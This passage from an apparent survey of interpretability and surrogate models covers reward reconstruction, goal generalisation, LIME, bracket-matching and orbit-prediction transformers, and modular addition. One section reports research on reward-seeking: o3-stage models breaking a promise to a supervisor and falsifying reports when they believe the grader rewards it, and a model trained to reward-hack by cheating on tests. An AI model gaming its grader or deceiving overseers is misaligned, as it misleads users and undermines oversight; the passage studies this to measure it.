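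On sentences not used to fit it, half of them toxic, the reconstructed reward classified 84.2% correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger, slightly more than the original reward in both cases. This higher accuracy counts against the reconstruction as a surrogate, because a faithful copy would also have reproduced the original's mistakes.

The accuracy figures also don't show that the information came from the trained model. A classifier fitted to texts already sorted into toxic and non-toxic groups will probably detect toxicity reasonably well, whatever produced the texts. A comparison with badly trained models provides better evidence. When the reinforcement learning had gone wrong, the reward recovered from the smaller model classified only about half of the sentences correctly, so the result depends on what the training achieved.

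Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered rewards to test whether these could replace the original. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts was 12.4% before reinforcement learning, 6.7% after training on the original reward, and 6.2% after training on the recovered one. Training on a reward recovered from a badly trained model raised the probability to 16.5%. The results for the larger model are less informative, because even the original reward lowered the probability only from 23.7% to 22.2%.

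The fitting procedure did not identify a unique reward function. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward function after each of 60 passes through the procedure. For the smaller model, they examined eight reward functions that classified sentences about equally well, with F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) above 0.80. Some gave toxic sentences large negative values, while others mainly gave non-toxic sentences large positive values.

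They see this variety as a strength, because different rewards might match different people's preferences, and they suggest limiting the range of allowed values if a single answer is needed. But all of the rewards came from one fitting run on the same data, so the differences between them are not evidence about anyone's preferences.

Two reward functions can classify text equally well and still produce quite different models when used for training. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless, but widening the gap between the rewards for toxic and non-toxic text is not, even if every sentence stays in the same class. In the earlier example, raising the second reward from 1 to 2 would leave the ranking unchanged but increase the response's final probability from 0.65 to 0.93.

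### Objectives that agree during training

An inferred reward function describes a model's behaviour on the inputs that researchers observed, which are often similar to the training inputs. Several objectives may predict the same behaviour on all of these inputs. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which it earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. "Collect the coin" and "go right" predict the same behaviour throughout training, so distinguishing them requires a level with the coin somewhere else.

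Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained agents on one or more tasks in succession, using more than 100 training sequences, and then observed them in more than 250 environments unlike those in training. The most noticeable features of the environments largely determined how the agents' apparent goals carried over. One therefore can't derive an as-if objective from the reward alone, because it depends partly on which features are easy to notice.

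Rival objectives can be harder to separate in language models. A model's objective might be to do what its developers or users want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. If the grader is accurate, both objectives produce the same behaviour in training. To separate them, a researcher has to change what the model believes about its grader, rather than simply move a coin.

### Giving a model beliefs about its grader

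*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure reward-seeking, the extent to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, studied models from several stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these were not the models that OpenAI released.

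Højmark and colleagues trained the models further on artificial news articles, textbooks and research papers written as if a chosen claim were true. Telling a model in its prompt what the grader likes would be simpler, but the model may not believe it, or may recognise a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

A single claim about what graders prefer would not be enough to show why the model's behavior changed. Suppose the documents imply that graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, to ordinary loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be optimizing for the grader's approval. It may also have inferred that users like them too, or it may write more of them just because the documents mention them so often.

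The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. The documents for one copy implied that the grader prefers comprehensions and another party, such as users, prefers loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the other party prefers them

If the rates are 70% and 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. Both copies read about both styles, so any effect of exposure alone raises both rates and cancels out of the gap. A model that favoured the other party would have a negative gap.

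Across 14 coding tests and three features of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late stages of the o3 run, though the size of the increase varied by test. The gaps changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the models had not just become more willing to follow anyone's stated preferences.

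The same method gave a more worrying result for honesty. In one test, a model has to promise its supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish its task without that tool. The documents implied either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
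|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test about falsifying official reports showed a similar pattern. It would be misleading to call the late-stage model honest or dishonest without saying what it believed about its grader.

A shorter account of the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes how the team checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the party it had learned to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack, which means getting high scores by cheating, for instance on the tests that check its code. Its average gap for comprehensions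 was 86 points, against 33 for the ordinary model. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, as Redwood had expected because it had learned to cheat only weakly.

These checks are good evidence that the gap measures which party a model sides with, but they don't show why the gap grew in o3. Reinforcement learning may have made the model more inclined to follow its grader, or it may have made the model so familiar with graders that it learned claims about them more thoroughly from the documents. The comparisons between other parties rule out a general improvement in learning from documents, but not one specific to graders.

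The result may also be specific to o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) failed to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks.

### Whether the model represents reward

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by what a model represents, but they measure behaviour. Two copies of a model are given text about the same parties and options, differing only in which party prefers which option. If the copies then behave differently, their weights must store something about this pairing that influences what they do, which is more than can be shown for most as-if objectives.

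This result is still far from showing that the model has an internal estimate of reward and uses it to choose actions. A habit such as "when writing code, follow the advice given in texts about graders" would produce the same gap without any such estimate. The test also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to avoid being changed by further training. The two would behave alike under supervision but might behave quite differently without it.

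The models' written reasoning offers more direct evidence. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, models from two stages of the o3 run mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. One late-stage model, asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray note saying that the grader rewarded even numbers and answered 4. Such reasoning shows that the model can think about its grader, but Højmark and colleagues warn that written reasoning often doesn't match the final action.

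Monitors that read a network's internal activity can detect thoughts that do not appear in its written output. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that one such monitor found awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. A model can be aware of a grader without pursuing its approval, just as a student can know who will mark an essay and still write what they believe.

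### Why training might favour reward-seeking

A model need not be told to seek reward for the tendency to spread. The penalised optimum shows how this could happen. Suppose a share p of a model's responses have some trait, such as reasoning about the grader. As we weaken the penalty by raising 1/β, the share changes at the rate

p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

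If 10% of responses have the trait and earn 0.2 more reward on average than the rest, their share initially grows by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018 per unit of 1/β. This happens even if the grader does not check for the trait and the trait does not cause the higher reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. Researchers can use it to test claims that they had mostly debated qualitatively. The team checked the framework on several models and training set-ups.

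The variety of training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety required by about the same factor.

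A small calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a strategy's weight grows by 1% at each training step in which it succeeds, and a general strategy starts with a thousandth of the weight of a trick that works in only one environment. After 1,000 steps in that environment, both have grown equally, so the trick still has a thousand times the weight. If the same 1,000 steps are spread evenly over ten environments, the trick succeeds in only 100 of them and its weight grows by a factor of 2.7. The general strategy succeeds in all 1,000, so its weight grows by a factor of about 21,000 and finishes at nearly eight times the trick's.

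This argument applies to any strategy that works everywhere, including honestly doing the task. With an accurate grader, honest work earns as much as reward-seeking, and variety favors neither. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader makes mistakes that a model can predict. The argument also does not depend on how a trait arises inside the network. Selection acts on how often a trait appears and how much reward comes with it, so a representation of reward would spread in the same way as a habit that happens to earn high scores.

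## Simplified copies of a network tested on new inputs

Researchers can also fit a simpler model directly to a network's outputs, without considering objectives. This copy gives nearly the same answers as the network but is easier to understand. It may not match the network on inputs unlike those used to fit it, and even a close match can leave out what a researcher wanted to explain.

### Copying a whole network or a single answer

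For a copy of a whole network with numerical outputs, a common measure of fidelity is

fidelity = 1 − (average squared difference between copy and network) / (variance of the network's outputs)

R², computed between the copy's outputs and the network's, is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for one that always gives the network's average output. For classifiers, one can count how often the copy and the network choose the same class.

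A simple model rarely matches a large network everywhere, so Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in 2016 to copy the network only in the neighbourhood of one input. Their method is called LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Explainers in the Wild*, describe how it works for images:

1. Software divides the image into patches of neighbouring, similar pixels.
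2. It makes many altered versions by blanking out random sets of patches, and runs the network on each version.
3. It gives each version a weight, which is smaller the less the version resembles the original.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which patches are visible.

The fitted coefficients are the explanation. Suppose a network gives a photograph a 90% probability of showing a dog. The probability falls to 50% if only the dog's head is visible, 30% if only the grass is visible, and 10% if both are blank. If all four versions count equally, the best linear copy is 0.05 + 0.5 × head + 0.3 × grass, where each patch counts as 1 if visible and 0 if not. If the version with both patches blank has no weight, the copy becomes −0.1 + 0.6 × head + 0.4 × grass, which fits the other three versions exactly but gives the blank one a probability of −10%. The importance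 of each patch depends partly on how wide a neighbourhood the researcher chooses.

The explanation also depends on how the software divides the picture into patches. Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez compared explanations for 70 photographs and distorted versions of them, such as blurred or compressed ones. They kept only the pairs for which an image classifier had the same two top classes. The explanations could still change drastically, partly because distortion changes the patches. They then weighted the altered pictures used to fit each simplified copy by a measure of how similar they look to people. This reduced the average difference between explanations from 1,181 to about 750 on the study's scale, although the results varied widely between images. More stable explanations are not necessarily more accurate, since the distortion may have changed the network's reasons.

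### High fidelity without the network's advantage

A copy can have high fidelity and still lack whatever makes the network better than a simple model. Suppose a linear function of the inputs explains 90% of the variance in some quantity, a nonlinear part uncorrelated with any linear function explains 7%, and the other 3% is noise. A network that learns everything but the noise explains 97%. The best linear copy of this network keeps only the linear part, so its fidelity is 0.90/0.97, or 0.93. But the copy explains 90% of the variance in the original quantity, the same as a linear regression fitted directly to the data, because it omits the nonlinear part, which is the network's only advantage over the regression.

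Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a similar pattern in data on medical insurance costs. A linear copy of a small network had a fidelity of 0.92 but predicted the actual costs less accurately than plain linear regression did. R² on those costs was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for the regression and 0.67 for the copy.

The copy can do worse than regression because it reproduces the network's errors. On the data used for fitting, no linear model can have a lower squared error than regression, so a linear copy can at best match it. But the shortfall here is suspiciously large, because if all the fits were exact and used the same data, adding a linear correction could raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Some of the gap probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted and tested the models.

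A second experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained a network on the middle 80% of the income range, made a linear copy, and also tested both at the two ends of the range:

| Income group | Fidelity | Network's error | Copy's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was about the same for the highest incomes as for the middle of the range, but the copy went from much less accurate than the network to more accurate. Measuring fidelity alone would not have revealed this reversal.

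The copy was built to match the network's predictions rather than actual house prices, but that does not help someone who wants to know why the network predicts well or whether to trust it on richer neighbourhoods.

### Bracket matching with fewer dimensions

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified copies of a network also agree with it on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting. After "( [ ]", for example, only the round bracket can close. The task was to predict closing brackets whose partners were at least 10 positions back.

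The transformers had two layers with one attention head each, and they appeared to learn much the same method that people have written by hand for this task. The first layer computes each position's nesting depth. The second attends to the most recent unmatched bracket at the current depth. In "( [ ]", the square brackets are at depth 2 and the round one is at depth 1. The current depth is 1, so the second layer should attend to the round bracket.

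Friedman and colleagues simplified the way the second layer matches queries to keys. They did this in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most.
- They grouped the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster.
- They gave all the attention to the bracket with the highest score instead of spreading it over several. This is called one-hot attention.

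The directions and clusters were chosen using 1,000 training sequences, but one-hot attention needs no data. Each copy changes only this step and keeps the rest of the transformer, unlike a linear formula fitted to outputs.

When the pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training with different bracket types, four directions were enough for the copy to make nearly the same predictions as the original. With new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the copy often disagreed with it. Copies made by clustering had the same problem. Sequences with familiar patterns are mostly short, so Friedman and colleagues tested short and long sequences with new patterns separately.

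The copies seem to have lost fine distinctions between depths. One of the strongest directions in the network's vectors separates odd depths from even ones. Suppose one entry of a vector is 2 for even depths and −2 for odd ones, and another is a tenth of the depth. If depths 1 to 10 are equally common, dropping the second entry removes only 2% of the variance, but it makes depths 3 and 5 indistinguishable. This may not matter in a simple sequence where only one bracket could be the right partner, but in a more complex one the copy may attend to the wrong bracket.

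The hardest test had up to 20 levels of nesting, twice the maximum in training. The original transformers were right about 75% of the time. A copy with eight directions did somewhat worse, failing in particular at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The copy with one-hot attention closely matched the original on all the other tests but did slightly better on this one.

A network can attend most to the right bracket and still give the wrong answer. If the right bracket gets 40% of the attention and the rest is spread over many others, those others can outweigh it. One-hot attention removes their influence, so the copy avoids the original's mistake. Using the eight-direction copy to predict how well the transformer handles deeper nesting would underestimate its accuracy, and using the one-hot copy would overestimate it.

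### The same test on computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger transformers, which had four layers with four attention heads each. They trained these models to predict the next character in Java code, using functions with up to three levels of nesting. They then simplified one attention head at a time by keeping only its strongest directions.

The copies agreed with the original more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which had not been in the training data. Deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference. This may be because real code has other clues to which bracket comes next, so the transformer depends less on counting depth.

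The gap also depended on the kind of token being predicted. It was small for spaces and Java keywords, which the model can often predict from nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in an unfamiliar language. This head seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came after it.

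The code comparison counted only characters that the original network had predicted correctly, so it could detect copies that generalise worse than the network but not copies that generalise better. The evidence for copies that overstate how well the network generalises comes from the bracket experiment.

Friedman and colleagues expect that fitting the copies to more varied data would help in some cases. But it would not help with a feature that matters for generalisation but accounts for little of the variance. Their experiments also changed only one part of a small network at a time, and simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger differences.

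These results also apply to mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in that field often simplify a network's internal vectors by projecting them onto a few directions or sorting them into clusters, and then work out an algorithm from this simplified copy. The algorithm describes the copy, so it can fail on new inputs where the copy and the network diverge, for the same reason that a formula fitted to the network's outputs can.

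### Orbits without a law of gravity

If a network predicts a physical system well, it might be possible to recover the physical law from its predictions. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tried this with a transformer of 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted the planets' next positions from their earlier ones, recorded at regular intervals. Its R² on new systems was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets had not moved.

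Kepler could predict orbits from their elliptical shape before Newton explained them by a force. Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe to find out whether the transformer had knowledge like Kepler's or like Newton's. The probe tests how a trained network generalises when it learns a new task from a few examples.

A simpler system shows how the probe works. A person starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers assign each position a 0 or a 1 at random, train the network further on 100 sequences labelled by their final position, and then test it on other sequences. If the network has learned to keep track of the position, it should give the same label to all sequences that end in the same place. The researchers repeat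 this with many random labellings.

A transformer scored 0.48 for treating identical positions alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An LSTM, the older design that failed the recall task described earlier, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Before this extra training, both networks' top predictions had always been legal moves.

Networks trained on the board game Othello had similar trouble. They tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, even when the pieces were in different places. This makes sense because their training rewarded only the prediction of legal moves, which did little to make them distinguish such boards.

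For orbits, the relevant state consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the transformer, each on a different simple function of this state. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

### Five formulas from one network

Vafa and colleagues then trained the transformer further to predict the strength of the gravitational force, and searched for a formula that described its predictions. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's mass and r the distance between them. They used symbolic regression, which tries many combinations of basic operations to find a formula that is both short and accurate. They ran it on five samples of 1,000 predictions each and got five different formulas, none of them close to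 Newton's.

One of the formulas was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not include the distance. The planets in the simulation have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so if m₁ is in solar masses, the formula gives about 0.54 for every planet, making the force effectively constant.

As a control, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple predictor, which estimated each force from the two most similar cases in the training data. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples, so neither the search method nor the amount of data made the task impossible.

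Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same trained network with the same weights, and the formula fitted to its outputs changed between samples. The experiment is good evidence that the transformer's force predictions do not follow Newton's law, since the control shows that the search would probably have found that law if they did. But a complicated function with no short formula could also lead the search to return a different poor approximation for each sample, so the result is only weak evidence that the network contains five laws.

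They also tried three general-purpose reasoning models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3. Each model received 450 positions from an orbit and 10 values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them either.

### Changing the training

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the training setup prevented the transformer from learning about forces. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own random starting vector. The vectors for neighbouring positions therefore started no more alike than those for distant ones, and training only partly corrected this. Without an accurate map of positions, the network could hardly calculate distances.

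Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors accumulated as it generated an orbit, so the predicted orbit often ended in the sun or far out in space. Adding noise to the input positions during training made the predictions more robust, and with the right amount of noise this version was more accurate than the one with intervals.

Liu and colleagues looked for forces with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in a network's internal vector, fitted to predict some known quantity. When the transformer had access to 100 past positions, probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9 and the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, at 0.998. When it had access to only two, probes recovered the force at 0.999 and the ellipse at only about 0.9. They call the network Keplerian in the 100-position case and Newtonian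 in the two-position case.

Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

If a planet's coordinate goes from 1.00 to 1.10 in one time step, it would reach 1.20 in the next with no force acting on it. If it reaches only 1.19, the force has changed the coordinate by −0.01. An accurate network that sees only two positions has to work out this change in some form to predict the next position. This calculation also weakens the evidence from the probes, because the acceleration is a weighted sum of three positions, and a probe could recover it from any internal vector that holds all three accurately.

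The change in training made the force easy to read from the network, but it did not yield Newton's law as a formula. The star's pull was the same in every simulated system, so the experiment did not test whether the network had learned how force depends on mass. The longer context gave better predictions many steps ahead, but Liu and colleagues suspect that a network based on forces would do better in unfamiliar situations.

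*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) changes the training more directly by adding the planet's energy, angular momentum and force as targets. A network trained this way learns the force from labels, so finding the force inside it would not show that predicting orbits is enough to learn the force.

### Changing the measurement

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, put the blame on the test instead. The inductive bias probe changes the network's weights, which could destroy the knowledge it is meant to detect. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared ways of reading the force, using 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data:

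| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the original positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Further training of the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Further training of the whole network | 0.05 |

The first row is a control showing that the network made the force easier to read than it was in the input. Further training made the planet's speed and distance harder to read from the later layers. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow extra training data, in which every star had the mass of the Sun.

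That explains one of Vafa's results better than the other. Vafa and colleagues used our own solar system to teach the transformer the direction and size of the force, but the five formulas came from a transformer that had learned from about 9,000 systems with stars of different masses.

When Internò and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the output of the linear probe, they found a 1/r² term plus a remainder that depended on distance and the star's mass. This result is closer to Newton's law than any of the five formulas, but it lacks the product of the two masses.

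Further training can also overstate what a network had already learned. In simulations of supernovae, the networks predicted the next state badly, and a linear probe found almost no information about the gas's internal energy, with a correlation of about 0.2. Further training of a whole network raised the correlation to 0.71, which Internò and colleagues interpret as the network learning about energy during the test.

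The two groups measure different things, so both could be right. A linear probe can show that the force is present in a network, while the inductive bias probe tests whether the network relies on such quantities when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues point out that many quantities may be readable from the same network, and a linear probe can't show which of them the network uses.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) give an example of this limit in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*. They simulated a controller that has to swing up a pole attached to a moving cart. They gave it the exact state of the cart and pole but added noise to its predictions of what would happen next. A probe still recovered the current state perfectly, while the predictions and the controller's performance got worse.

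The choice of orbits can also make it impossible to determine the force law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) illustrates this with a circular orbit, where two different force fields can produce the same acceleration all the way round. Because the distance never changes, such an orbit can't show how the force depends on distance.

### Predicting properties instead of outputs

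A fitted surrogate can still be useful for studying a general property of a network rather than its output on each new input. For example, Li and colleagues fitted Gaussian processes to networks' predictions, and the fitted kernels can help predict how well the networks will perform.

Li and colleagues used a kernel with a separate length scale for each input feature. A long scale means the feature has to change a lot before the output does. They fitted one kernel to the training data and another to the networks' predictions on separate validation data, then compared the two sets of length scales. If the networks vary along the same features as the data, the two sets should be similar.

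The more similar they were, the smaller the generalisation gap (how much larger the error is on test data than on training data). Across several types of network and lengths of training, the correlation between similarity and the gap ranged from −0.53 to −0.86, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. However, these correlations compare different datasets, and some datasets may be harder than others.

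In a more practical test, Li and colleagues compared 32 network designs on each of seven datasets, as an engineer choosing a design might. The expected relationship appeared in five. In one of the two exceptions, networks with a particular non-linear function reversed the relationship, possibly because the kernel describes such networks badly. The other exception may have occurred because Gaussian processes fit that dataset poorly in general.

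The surrogate can also estimate which training examples matter most. Measuring this directly means removing an example, training the network again and seeing what changes. With a Gaussian process, a single fit is enough to calculate the effect of leaving out each example. Suppose two examples have target values of 1 and 2, the process has an average of 0, and the kernel gives the two points a correlation of 0.5. If the second example is left out, the process predicts 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for it, which is 1.5 too low. If the first is left out, the process predicts 0.5 × 2 = 1 for it, which is correct. The second example therefore has more influence.

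Li and colleagues compared these estimates with the results of retraining networks without particular examples. The same examples generally had the most influence under both methods, although the surrogate overestimated the influence of examples at the edge of the data. The test used a simple function of one variable, and all their experiments were limited to regression with feed-forward networks.

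Refitting the kernel at different stages of training also reproduced a known tendency of neural networks to learn slow variation before fast variation. The kernel contained only low frequencies early in training, and higher ones appeared later. In untrained networks, the kernel showed that adding many layers made the outputs change so rapidly that nearby inputs had almost unrelated outputs. This happened at 256 layers for one common non-linear function and at 512 for a sine function.

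## Surrogates checked against the network's internal workings

For a few kinds of network, researchers have both a surrogate and a detailed account of how the network works internally, so they can check whether a surrogate that predicts the network's behaviour also describes the computation behind it. Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, has become a standard task for these comparisons because it is simple and small networks can learn it perfectly.

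### An objective that predicts the weights

A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, because the clock starts again after 12. This is addition modulo 12. Each hour is 30° on the clock face, so adding 3 to 10 means turning 300° and then another 90°. The total, 390°, is a full circle plus 30°, which is 1 o'clock. In experiments, the modulus p is usually a prime number such as 59. A network receives two numbers, a and b, and outputs a score for each of the p possible answers c.

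One suitable score is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is highest when c is the right answer. The frequency k is the number of times the wave repeats as c runs through the possible answers. On the 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. With a wave of frequency 1, the right answer scores 1, but the wrong answer 2 still scores 0.87. Adding a wave of frequency 5 raises the right answer's score to 2, while no wrong answer scores more than 1.

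Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, worked out which solution training should prefer. Their networks have one hidden layer, and each neuron adds

(u_a + v_b)² · w_c

to the score of answer c, where u, v and w are lists of p weights. The margin is the smallest gap, over all pairs of inputs, between the right answer's score and the best wrong answer's score. Scaling up all the weights would widen it, so a fair comparison needs networks of equal size. Morwani and colleagues measure size by the L2,3 norm, which cubes the length of each neuron's combined list of weights, adds the cubes and takes the cube root. An earlier theorem covers training with a small penalty on this norm. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the margin of the lowest-loss network approaches the widest possible. The margin is therefore an as-if objective.

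Suppose that training covers all p² pairs of inputs and that the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons. Every network with the widest possible margin then has two properties:

- Each neuron uses a single frequency. Its weights u, v and w are cosine waves of that frequency, and the phases (starting angles) of u and v add up to the phase of w.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

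For p = 59, this means at least 232 neurons and 29 frequencies.

A neuron should use only one frequency because its effect on the average gap depends on the product of three amplitudes, one each from u, v and w, while the norm limits the sum of their squares. Splitting the weights equally between two frequencies divides each amplitude by √2 and each product by 2.83, so the two products together give only 71% of what a single frequency would.

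Using every frequency equally makes all wrong answers score the same. With p = 59 and waves of height 1, the right answer scores 29 and every wrong one scores −0.5. Leaving out a frequency would make some wrong answers score higher than others.

The trained networks matched these predictions. With the squared activation and a penalty on the L2,3 norm, the margin approached the theoretical maximum, almost all the power in each neuron's weights was in one frequency, and every frequency appeared. The theorem does not cover networks with the more common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an ordinary penalty on squared weights. In these networks, about 90% of a typical neuron's power was in its strongest frequency.

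Inspection thus confirmed the surrogate in unusual detail. This derivation describes individual weights, whereas the ideal statistician's formula for coins describes only forecasts. Morwani and colleagues also constructed a network that fits every pair without using single frequencies, though with a smaller margin, so the training data alone would not have determined the weights.

### Two ways to add on a circle

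In 2023, Nanda and colleagues examined the internal workings of a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition and found that it represented the numbers as points on circles and added their angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this algorithm the Clock and describes another, the Pizza, that computes the same answers differently.

Both algorithms start by placing each number on a circle. If we measure angles from 12 o'clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The Clock multiplies coordinates, using identities such as

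cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

This gives the point at 30°, or 1 o'clock. The Pizza instead averages the two points to get (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30° again. The network can roughly double the angle using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLU layers calculate absolute values easily, whereas the multiplication in the Clock relies on attention.

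The Pizza's score for the right answer depends on how far the midpoint is from the centre. 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 both make 1 o'clock, but the distance is 0.26 for the first and 0.97 for the second. The Clock would score both sums equally. The Pizza also fails completely when two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A network can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33%.

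They compared two transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, while the other always gave both numbers equal attention. Both added perfectly, so a surrogate that predicts only the chosen answer would fit them equally well. Two tests separated them:

| Test | Equal attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

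Gradient symmetricity measures whether small changes to the first number's vector affect the scores the same way as changes to the second's. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two vectors, so it should score 1. Distance irrelevance is close to 0 if the right answer's score depends on the difference between the two numbers, as it does in the Pizza, and closer to 1 if it doesn't. By both measures, the network with equal attention uses the Pizza and the other looks more like the Clock.

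Distance irrelevance can be calculated from the output scores alone. A surrogate fitted to those scores, and not just to the chosen answers, could therefore have revealed a difference without anyone examining the network's internal workings, but only if the right formula was among the candidates. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the equal-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. Someone who had considered only the Clock formula might have taken the 75% as rough confirmation that the network used it.

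The algorithm a network learns depends on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues varied the attention continuously between the two extremes and found that networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the attention approached the ordinary kind. In wider networks, the switch happened closer to ordinary attention. They suggest that width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention, because each attention weight is still a single number.

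Many of their networks did not cleanly fit either description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in a circle. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves.

### A few frequencies instead of all of them

Transformers trained on this task typically use three to seven frequencies, whereas the margin theorem would require 29 for p = 59. The theorem assumes that the network has one hidden layer and that each number is input as a fixed list of zeros with a single 1. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) traced the difference to these assumptions. Adding a second hidden layer, or letting the network learn its own vectors for the numbers, sharply reduces the number of frequencies.

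Transformers with learned vectors therefore don't contradict the theorem, but the as-if objective makes a wrong prediction if we apply it to them unchanged. McCracken and colleagues do not know why the drop occurs. They do show that a few frequencies are enough for a reasonable margin. If m frequencies are chosen at random for a modulus n, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

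m > [2·ln n − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

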